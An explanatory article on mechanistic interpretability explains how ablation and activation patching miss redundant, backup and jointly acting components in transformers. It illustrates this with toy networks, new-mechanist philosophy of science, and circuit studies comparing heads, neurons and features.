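# Locating redundant and jointly acting components in neural networks

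## Networks, components and four ways two parts can share a task

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, part by part, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, much like reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled file. Much of the work is locating the parts of the network that produce a chosen behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The usual experiment is ablation, in which researchers replace a part's activation (the number or vector that it computes on a given input) with a value that removes its normal information, then run the network again. If the behaviour suffers, they conclude that the part helps produce it.

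This works well when every part does a separate job. It goes wrong when two parts can each do the same job, when one takes over after the other is removed, and when neither has any effect without the other. Toy networks with only two parts are enough to show why. But the cases researchers care about come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A few facts about transformers determine which kinds of sharing can arise and where.

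### The forward pass

A transformer language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers call this computation the forward pass, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full.

A transformer starts with a table that supplies one vector, the embedding, for each input token. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every later layer reads the stream and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description. The stream does no processing of its own. At any point it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and what a layer adds stays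 there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies the stream vectors $x_j$ at those positions by a learned matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the weighted sum to the stream at position $i$:

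$$\text{head output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

In the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an attention head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary" and so move the name to the position where the model predicts the next word.

The heads in a layer all read the same stream in parallel, and each adds its output independently of the others. Removing one head therefore does not change what the others in its layer read, so they cannot respond to the removal. Any component that compensates for another must be downstream of it.

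The other kind of layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and applies a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

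After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at the final position into one score per token of the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output})\,W_U + x_n W_U$$

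Here $x_n$ is the embedding of the last token. A model with no layers would have only that last term, and could do no better than guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Transformers rescale the stream just before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the terms no longer simply add. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by fixing the factor at its value in the normal run.

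### Measuring a behaviour with the logit difference

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, predicts "Mary" as the next word. The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this pattern, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a value of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, which is compatible with that ratio because softmax divides probability over the entire vocabulary, while the logit difference compares just two names.

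A single logit means little because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the logit for John from the logit for Mary removes this arbitrary baseline. It also removes the contribution of any component that promotes both names equally, so a researcher can study how the model picks Mary over John separately from how it predicts a name at all.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that the logit difference suits a model whose components' effects add together. Suppose a component always lowers the logit of a duplicated name by 1. In the example sentence, it adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components are doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead, because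 it rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls. If a model currently favours "John", crude damage that pushes it towards random guessing will look like progress towards "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### Crediting a component

A component is any unit that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations. Attributing a behaviour to a component means claiming that the component helps produce that behaviour, usually with a number for how much it contributes.

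One such number can be computed without intervention, by multiplying what the head wrote to the stream in the normal run by the column of $W_U$ for "Mary" minus the column for "John". The result is the head's own term in the sum above. McGrath and colleagues show that this corresponds to the direct effect, the part of a component's effect on the output that does not pass through later components. Ablation measures the total effect by changing the component, letting everything after it respond, and comparing the outputs. A head whose only role is to feed later heads has a total effect but no direct one. The opposite case, a direct effect with no total effect, also occurs and causes a good deal of trouble.

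A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the Mary-and-John task that contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

### Four toy networks

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that experiments of this kind systematically miss redundant causes, and proposes building toy models with deliberate redundancy. Four very small models cover the main cases. Each has an output Y and two parts, A and B, which can be 1 (on) or 0 (off). Ablating a part sets it to 0.

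- Duplicates: A and B are both on, and Y = A or B. Either part is enough.
- Backup: again Y = A or B, but B turns on only if A is off. In the normal run A does the work and B stays at 0.
- Conjunctive: both are on, and Y = A and B.
- Additive: both are on, and Y = A + B, so that Y starts at 2.

Writers on causation call the redundant cases overdetermination (the duplicates) and preemption (the backup). The loss in the table is the normal value of Y minus its value after the ablation.

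| Network | Normal run | Normal Y | Loss from ablating A | Loss from ablating B | Loss from ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunctive | A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | A = 1, B = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher can treat the losses as shares of the output only in the additive network, where the two losses of 1 add up to the full output of 2. In the conjunctive network, each part appears to account for all of Y, so the losses add up to twice the output. Ablating the parts separately gives the same pair of losses in both networks, so telling the networks apart requires ablating both parts together.

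*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds three of the four cases in a one-layer transformer with two heads and a one-dimensional residual stream. Each head writes a 1 to the stream, so the next function receives $x = 2$ with both heads intact, 1 with one ablated and 0 with both ablated. If that function is $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, and the network is conjunctive. If it is $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0, and the heads are duplicates. $\text{ReLU}(x)$ gives the additive network, though in that case the paper has one head write 1.5 so that the two contributions differ. The heads do the same thing in the conjunctive and duplicate networks, so whether they act jointly or redundantly depends on the function that reads their sum.

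The backup network needs a second layer because B has to read A's output. Setting $B = \text{ReLU}(1-A)$ works. Nothing downstream has to act as an "or" gate, because A + B is already 1 in the normal run, 1 with either part ablated, and 0 with both ablated. Duplicates are harder to get. If two heads write the same thing directly to the logits, their contributions add, so ablating either one produces a loss. Something after the heads has to saturate for that loss to disappear.

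This fits Mueller's account of real models, in which components that promote the same output often have additive effects, so each can be found by itself. In 2024 he knew of documented backups in large language models but of no clear case of simultaneous duplicates. A year later Chen and colleagues classified some connections inside GPT-2 small as "or" gates and found that removing one of them changed the output little, so the duplicates network probably has counterparts in real models.

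### Freezing B

The rows for duplicates and backup have identical losses, although the two networks work differently. B contributes all along when it is a duplicate, but as a backup it does nothing until A is removed. More ablation will not distinguish the two networks, because A, B and the pair are the only possible ablations.

What distinguishes them is B's response to the loss of A, so the experimenter has to prevent that response. Run the network normally and record the value of B. Then ablate A, hold B at the recorded value, and compute Y. For the duplicates, the recorded value is 1, Y is "0 or 1", and nothing is lost. For the backup network the recorded value is 0, Y is "0 or 0", and the whole output disappears. (In the conjunctive and additive networks B never depended on A, so freezing it makes no difference and the loss stays at 1.)

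McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's total effect from its direct effect. Plain ablation measured A's total effect. Freezing B blocked the route from A through B, so ablating A then measured only its direct effect. In the backup network, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 0, because B takes over when A is ablated.

The reverse test, with B ablated and A held at 1, gives a loss of 0 in both redundant networks. The test therefore also shows which member of a backup pair is the stand-in. In a large model, whatever combines A and B into Y must not be frozen, or ablating A would appear harmless in the conjunctive network too.

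### The problem with testing parts one at a time

Researchers searching an unfamiliar model do not know in advance which component to freeze, and commonly begin by ablating components one at a time. In both redundant networks, this procedure gives A and B each a score of 0, the same score it would give a part with no connection to Y. Anyone who keeps only the components whose removal causes a measurable loss will discard both A and B, leaving a circuit that cannot produce the output.

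A null result from removing components is therefore ambiguous. Ferrando and colleagues report that in early studies of transformers, removing a significant fraction of the attention heads often did little harm to performance, and they describe this as a sign of sparsity in the models' capabilities. That may be correct, but heads that compensate for one another's removal would produce the same result.

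Real activations are continuous, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mueller considers two neurons that can each drive a third close to its maximum activation. The third neuron is only slightly more active with both than with one, so ablating either lowers its activation a little, whereas in the toy network it has no effect. But researchers usually keep a component only if its effect exceeds some threshold, so they can discard components with small effects along with those that have none.

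Backups are a little easier to find than exact duplicates. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the main component and miss only the backup. This holds when the backup is a partial replacement, as Heimersheim and Nanda say it tends to be in practice. The researcher can then ablate the main component and look for components that have become important. It fails in the toy network, where the replacement is perfect and A scores 0. Exact duplicates offer no such starting point, and testing combinations blindly soon takes a lot of compute. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

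## What counts as an entity and an activity in a neural network

Counting 144 heads and 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small assumes that the heads are the model's parts. A researcher could just as well start with its 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 680 million pairs. Biologists face the same choice when they divide a brain into regions, cells or molecules. Since the 1990s, philosophers of science known as the new mechanists have tried to say what a mechanism is and how scientists find its parts. Several recent writers have applied their ideas to neural networks.

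### Definitions of a mechanism

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) gave a much-cited definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from set-up conditions to termination conditions. In a nerve cell, the ion channels are entities and opening is one of their activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists this definition with several rivals. Stuart Glennan (2002) defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts, where stable generalisations describe how a change in one part changes another. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) define it as a structure that performs a function through its component parts, their operations and their organisation.

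In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) finds that the definitions differ mostly in wording. All of them require organisation, and that requirement is enough to sort the four toy networks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, following the philosopher William Wimsatt, contrasts mechanisms with aggregates such as a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains. Swapping two grains doesn't change the mass, and adding or removing a grain changes it by that grain's mass. The additive network, with Y = A + B, is also an aggregate. Single ablations, the simplest experiment, gave correct shares only in this network, which is the least like a mechanism of the four.

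The other three networks are organised. In the duplicates and conjunctive networks, A and B are interchangeable, but removing them one after the other does not lower Y in equal steps. In the backup network, A and B are not interchangeable, because B responds to A but A does not respond to B.

Requiring entities to engage in activities separates duplicates from backups, which ablation alone could not do. On a strict reading, both duplicates belong to the mechanism that produces Y, but an idle backup does not, because it has no activity. However, new mechanists hold that every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines what belongs to it. The backup B is idle if the phenomenon is that Y equals 1 in an undamaged network, but if the phenomenon is that Y stays at 1 when A fails, then A's failure is the set-up condition and B's activity keeps Y at 1.

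### Decomposition and localisation

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two heuristics that scientists use to find mechanisms, decomposition and localisation. Decomposition divides a system either functionally, into the sub-tasks that its behaviour seems to require, or structurally, into physical parts. Localisation then assigns each sub-task to a part. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies both heuristics to deep learning.

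For the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher might guess that the model has to detect which name occurs twice, find the other one and output it. Dividing the task into these steps is a functional decomposition, while listing the model's heads and MLP layers is a structural one. A researcher who claims that a particular head carries "Mary" to the end of the sentence is localising a sub-task. Ablating the head tests this claim, because the name should no longer reach the end of the sentence if the claim is right.

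Both heuristics depend on what Herbert Simon called near decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts of a component interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it, so a researcher who studies the component in isolation learns roughly what it does within the system. If the outside connections are just as strong, changing one component changes what its neighbours do, and the sub-tasks no longer correspond to separate components. In the backup network, for example, B turns on in isolation but stays off when A is working. A strict application of Simon's criterion would treat A and B as a single component, and ablating that component would give the correct loss of 1.

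Every component of a transformer reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so a transformer seems far from nearly decomposable. But Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that each attention head works on a small subspace of the residual stream, and that the subspaces of different heads need not overlap. Heads that read and write in separate subspaces hardly affect one another. How separate trained models keep these subspaces is an empirical question, and two heads are coupled whenever one compensates for the other.

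Mechanists concede that localisation can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a heuristic that scientists sometimes have to abandon because a mechanism's components may be spread out. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein reports the philosopher Michael Silberstein's harsher view that properties of a whole brain network constrain what its regions do, so nobody can explain the network by taking it apart. If mechanists respond by no longer requiring localisable parts, Silberstein says, the word "mechanism" becomes trivially broad.

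### One prediction described as a mechanism

Each element of the 2000 definition has a counterpart in a single forward pass.

| Element | In the Mary-and-John prediction |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" |
| Set-up conditions | Trained weights, and the embeddings of the sentence's tokens |
| Entities | Heads and MLP layers, or smaller units inside them |
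| Activities | Attending, copying, suppressing |
| Organisation | The order of the layers, and which components read what others have written |
| Termination conditions | The logits at the final position |

A head attends to position $j$ when its weight $a_{ij}$ is large, but other matrices determine what it does with the attended token. The vector $x_j W_{OV} W_U$ lists how much the head would raise or lower each logit if it put all its weight on position $j$. The head copies the attended token if that token's own entry is large and positive, and suppresses it if the entry is strongly negative. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore push the output in opposite directions, which is one reason Millière and Buckner warn against drawing strong conclusions from attention patterns.

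One example of attending and copying is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds the earlier "cat", attends to the word after it, and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. A component can also suppress another component instead of a token. In the backup network, for example, A suppresses B while A is working.

Which components count as entities also depends on the phenomenon being explained. A component that promotes "Mary" and "John" equally is part of the mechanism that predicts a name, but not of the one that picks Mary over John.

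Rabiza does the same for an image classifier. The set-up is a trained network with an image loaded, the activities are the network's filtering and pooling operations, and the process terminates when a softmax gives a probability for each class. It is a slight worry that the scheme is so easy to apply, because any program that runs from an input to an output has a start, some steps and an end. Fitting the scheme is therefore weak evidence that the parts identified are the ones that matter.

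### Conditions on a good explanation

Some mechanists would deny that a neural network is a mechanism, because its specification leaves out the hardware. Rabiza replies that such a description is a mechanism sketch, which gives the functional organisation and deliberately omits the physical detail. The omission seems harmless for explaining why a model prefers "Mary".

Millière and Buckner worry more about descriptions that contain every detail and still explain nothing. A researcher could in principle write out an entire language model as one enormous mathematical function, but that would only redescribe what the model does. A mechanistic explanation identifies intermediate steps that a researcher can intervene on and predicts what those interventions will change.

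*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns this into a definition of the field. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is falsifiable, concerns the model itself rather than a chatbot or agent built around it, refers to things really present in the model, and gives a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps.

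A chain describes some of the toy networks better than others. In the backup network, one chain runs through A. The duplicates have two complete chains, so an explanation that traced only one would have no gaps but would leave out the other chain. In the conjunctive network, neither chain reaches Y without the other, so the explanation has to include the point where they join.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a second requirement, which rules out an explanation that omits one of the duplicates. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the model's intermediate activations layer by layer. An explanation of the duplicates network that includes only A gives the right output, since A is enough for Y = 1. But it supplies the next layer with 1, while the next layer of the real network receives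 A + B = 2. For the backup network, an explanation that includes only A is faithful in both senses on normal runs, because B is at 0. These results agree with the strict reading of "activity", under which both duplicates belong in the explanation and an idle backup does not.

### Neurons and directions

All of this assumes that A and B are the right units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to any meaningful role. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now think that models store concepts as directions in activation space, each spread over many neurons. A layer can hold more of these directions than it has neurons if they are almost, but not exactly, at right angles to one another.

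Researchers commonly find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned set. Rabiza describes a study at the AI company Anthropic in which Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions, usually called features. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

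Changing the unit can change whether a computation looks redundant. Let A and B be two neurons in the same layer that always fire together, and describe their activity by a sum and a difference instead:

$$s = A + B, \qquad d = A - B$$

In the normal run of the duplicates network, A = B = 1, so s = 2. The neurons always agree, so d = 0 on every input, and the next layer reads only s. Ablating the direction s sets both neurons to 0, and Y falls from 1 to 0. Treated as one part, s therefore accounts for the whole output, although each neuron scored 0 separately.

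The redundancy remains in the function that turns s into Y. A researcher who only sets s to 0 will find one indispensable component in each of the duplicates, conjunctive and additive networks. To distinguish the three, the researcher can halve s, which has the same effect on Y as ablating one neuron.

The backup pair needs one more step because A and B are in different layers. If both write along the same direction of the residual stream, the stream after B holds A + B along that direction, which is 1 whether or not A is working. Ablating the direction after B removes the whole output, so a search over directions finds a single component where a search over heads would find none.

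Whether a direction is an entity depends on how one defines the parts of a mechanism. Glennan (1996) required parts that a scientist could in principle take out of the mechanism and study elsewhere. An attention head meets this requirement because a researcher can copy its matrices and apply them to any vectors, but a direction by itself is a list of numbers that has no effect until another component uses it. Other mechanists identify parts by their contribution to the mechanism, and a direction would qualify if it affects what later layers compute.

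The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its settings. With a larger learned set, one feature tends to split into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose the size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers have to posit and then discover, and they argue that a model has one ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures. On that view, feature splitting means that the tool isn't good enough yet. Williams and colleagues reject a single true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them are the real parts, and on this view researchers should expect features to split when they change the resolution. The two positions differ less in practice than in principle, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation to give someone depends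 on how much precision that person needs.

### Circuits for six tasks at two sizes of unit

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how the choice of unit affects real circuits. They studied five language models (two Gemma 2, two Llama 3.2 and one Qwen3, with 2 to 4 billion parameters) on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard parts of the question-answering benchmark ARC.

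For each of 1,000 examples per task, one study scored every unit with a fast approximation to activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on a slightly altered prompt. It kept the top 10% of units for each example and defined a task's circuit as the units kept in at least half the examples. The study ran this procedure with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units (234 to 1,188 per model), and again with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). It then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

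The table gives results for two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, in that order.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

On every task except Boolean logic, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLP layers did clearly more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each. But ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as ablating its own, because the circuits consisted largely of the same units. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The neuron-level circuits hardly overlapped except between the two halves of ARC, and each task depended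 far more on its own circuit than on another task's.

There were two exceptions. Ablating the heads and MLP layers exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so a large unit can be fairly specific. Ablating the neuron-level circuit for the Mary-and-John task left accuracy on that task unchanged. This may be because the neuron-level search considered only MLP neurons and so excluded the relevant components. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads.

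Neurons may have low consistency because different neurons carry the same direction on different prompts. If so, circuits of features should be more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this in one model, Gemma-2-2B, using features from a published set of sparse autoencoders. The feature circuits were about as task-specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This result is preliminary, and a better set of directions might do better, but it is evidence against the idea that switching to features will solve the consistency problem.

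The choice of scoring method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. With heads and MLP layers as units, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of all the units that appeared in either, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### The carving problem

The definitions of a mechanism give no rule for choosing between the consistent circuits and the specific ones. Franklin-Hall had already made this complaint more generally. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, channels open, ions rush in and a wave of depolarisation travels along the cell. She compares this with a model that divides the cell into four large chunks. The neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases its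 contents. Every statement in this model is true and causal, and its parts are organised, but it explains almost nothing.

She calls the fault a carving error, and it is easy to reproduce in a transformer. If we divide GPT-2 small into four blocks of three layers, each block reads the residual stream, changes it and passes it on. Ablating any one block would probably ruin the prediction.

Craver has proposed that real components can be detected by independent methods, can be used to change other things, exist under normal conditions, and have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons pass all four tests as currently stated, and also pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability, which requires that intervening on the part changes the whole and vice versa. She is also dissatisfied with accepting whatever parts scientists accept, which she compares to defining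 a species as any group that taxonomists recognise as one.

She finds stability the most promising criterion and tries to make it more precise, suggesting that a part may be a component only if its relevant properties are stable under all the conditions in which the whole behaviour is stable. Quarter-neurons pass this test too, but she notes in a footnote that a mechanism with redundant subsystems can be more stable than any one of them. In both redundant toy networks Y stays at 1 after A has failed, so the test would disqualify A, and by the same reasoning B, which is the same mistake that single ablation leads to. The combined signal A + B is more stable, since it stays at 1 in the backup network and never drops below the 1 that Y needs in the duplicates network. By the stability criterion, then, the direction is a better candidate for a component than the two parts that write to it.

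According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists generally hold that mechanisms have no ready-made boundaries in nature, and that relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to them. This criterion excludes parts that affect nothing, such as a membrane that merely vibrates whenever the cell fires, but it still allows quarter-neurons to count as components, since each quarter is relevant.

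Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Dividing GPT-2 small into four blocks of layers might suit an engineer who has to spread it over four chips, but be useless to someone who wants to know how the model predicts "Mary". A drawback of this answer is that the number of parts doing a job also depends on the purpose. The duplicates count as one part for a researcher who can edit directions, but as two for a researcher who can only switch off neurons, since switching off just one has no effect.

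## What ablation and patching measure

In the toy networks, disabling a part is simple because each part is either on or off. A transformer component outputs a vector, and no vector means "off". Researchers therefore have to decide what to replace the output with, which prompt to make the replacement on, and how much of the rest of the network to allow to respond. Each choice changes how to interpret the result.

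### One intervention, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain head in GPT-2 small helps the model choose "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, so it needs a second prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. Following the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the researcher would:

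1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt.
2. Cache (store) the head's activation.
3. Start a run on the clean prompt and replace the head's activation with the cached one.
4. Let all later layers run as usual on the altered stream.
5. Compare the logit difference with its value in an ordinary clean run.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copied in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. They put the result on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

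$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after patching a head, the patch has restored half of the behaviour.

Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a name, so a component that merely makes the model predict some name will probably have a similar activation in both, and swapping that activation will do little. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where the model stores the prompt's language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark.

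### What to put in a component's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacement values. $A(x)$ denotes the activation of component A on prompt $x$.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if A adds nothing to the stream? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$, the average over many prompts | Does it matter how A's output varies between prompts? |
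| Resample | $A(x')$ for a random prompt $x'$ | Does A's output have to come from this prompt? |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched corrupted prompt | Does A carry the fact that differs between the two prompts? |
| Optimal | the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage | How well could the model do with no information from A about the prompt? |

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. They choose the constant by minimising the average distance $\mathcal{L}$ between the ablated model's output and the normal one:

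$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, A = a),\; M(x)\big)$$

In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Replacing a component's output can hurt the model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so later layers either process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the component.

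Every method risks some spoofing. Zero is an arbitrary value, and a head's output may never come near it. The mean of many activations can be a vector that no prompt produces. A resampled activation is real but may contradict the rest of the stream, for instance by indicating "Alice" in a sentence about Mary. Taking the activation from a matched prompt reduces the contradiction because the two prompts share most of their words, but this also means the activation still carries some information about the original. The optimal constant need not be a natural activation either, though it is the constant that disrupts later layers least.

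The toys show how much the choice matters once their parts vary. Let an input signal be on for half of all inputs and off for the rest. In the duplicates, conjunctive and additive networks, A and B both copy the signal. In the backup network A copies it, and B turns on only when the signal is on and A is off. Fractional values of A need a rule for combining, so the duplicates and conjunctive networks use the ReLU functions from Chen and colleagues, and the backup network adds its two parts. This is the average error in Y after ablating A:

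| Value inserted for A | Duplicates | Backup | Conjunctive | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Resample | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All of the error under mean and resample ablation comes from spoofing, where the inserted value turns Y on even though the signal is off. This error makes the two methods appear to detect the redundant parts that zero ablation misses. Optimal ablation avoids spoofing by inserting 0.

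In the conjunctive network, however, optimal ablation inserts 1, which lets B determine Y without help, and B carries the same signal as A. The score of 0 is a correct answer to Li and Janson's question, since the model can do perfectly well with no information from A. But it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which parts the network actually uses. (If A and B carried different signals, no constant could replace A and the score would be above 0.)

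The methods also disagree about components whose output never changes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found an example in a model built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights so that the correct circuit is known. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and ruins the output, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

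### Noising and denoising

Noising copies a corrupted activation into an otherwise clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is needed. Denoising copies a clean activation into an otherwise corrupted run to test whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour.

In the toy examples, the corrupted input turns every part off, so Y is 0. Noising then measures how far Y falls from its value in the clean run, and denoising measures how far it rises from 0.

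| Network | Noising A | Noising B | Denoising A | Denoising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conjunctive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either duplicate is enough for Y on its own, so neither is needed, whereas Y needs both conjunctive parts together. All four rows differ, so patching single parts in both directions can distinguish these networks, while single ablations could not. The idle backup still scores 0 in both directions because its clean activation is 0 and copying that into another run changes nothing.

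Denoising results depend on how late a component comes in the network and on what the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged, which two-part networks don't show. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already contains the results of everything upstream, so restoring a late component can be enough to restore a behaviour even if that component does little of the computation. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel", denoising the head also restores the answer, because the neuron still receives "Peace".

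Noising and denoising can rank the same components differently in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all the heads in several models by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. They attribute the disagreement to an interaction between a component and the rest of the network, which noising includes and denoising leaves out. This interaction tends to grow as the prompts become less alike, so running only one direction seems fairly safe for prompts that differ by a word, and risky otherwise.

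### Total, direct and indirect effects

We can write the total effect, the direct effect, and the indirect effect (the part that passes through later components) as formulas. Let $a$ be the normal value of A and $a'$ its replacement, and let $L(a)$ be the values of later components when A has the value $a$. Then $Y(a', L(a))$ is the output with A changed and later components held at their normal values.

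$$\text{total} = Y(a, L(a)) - Y(a', L(a'))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(a, L(a)) - Y(a', L(a))$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(a', L(a)) - Y(a', L(a'))$$

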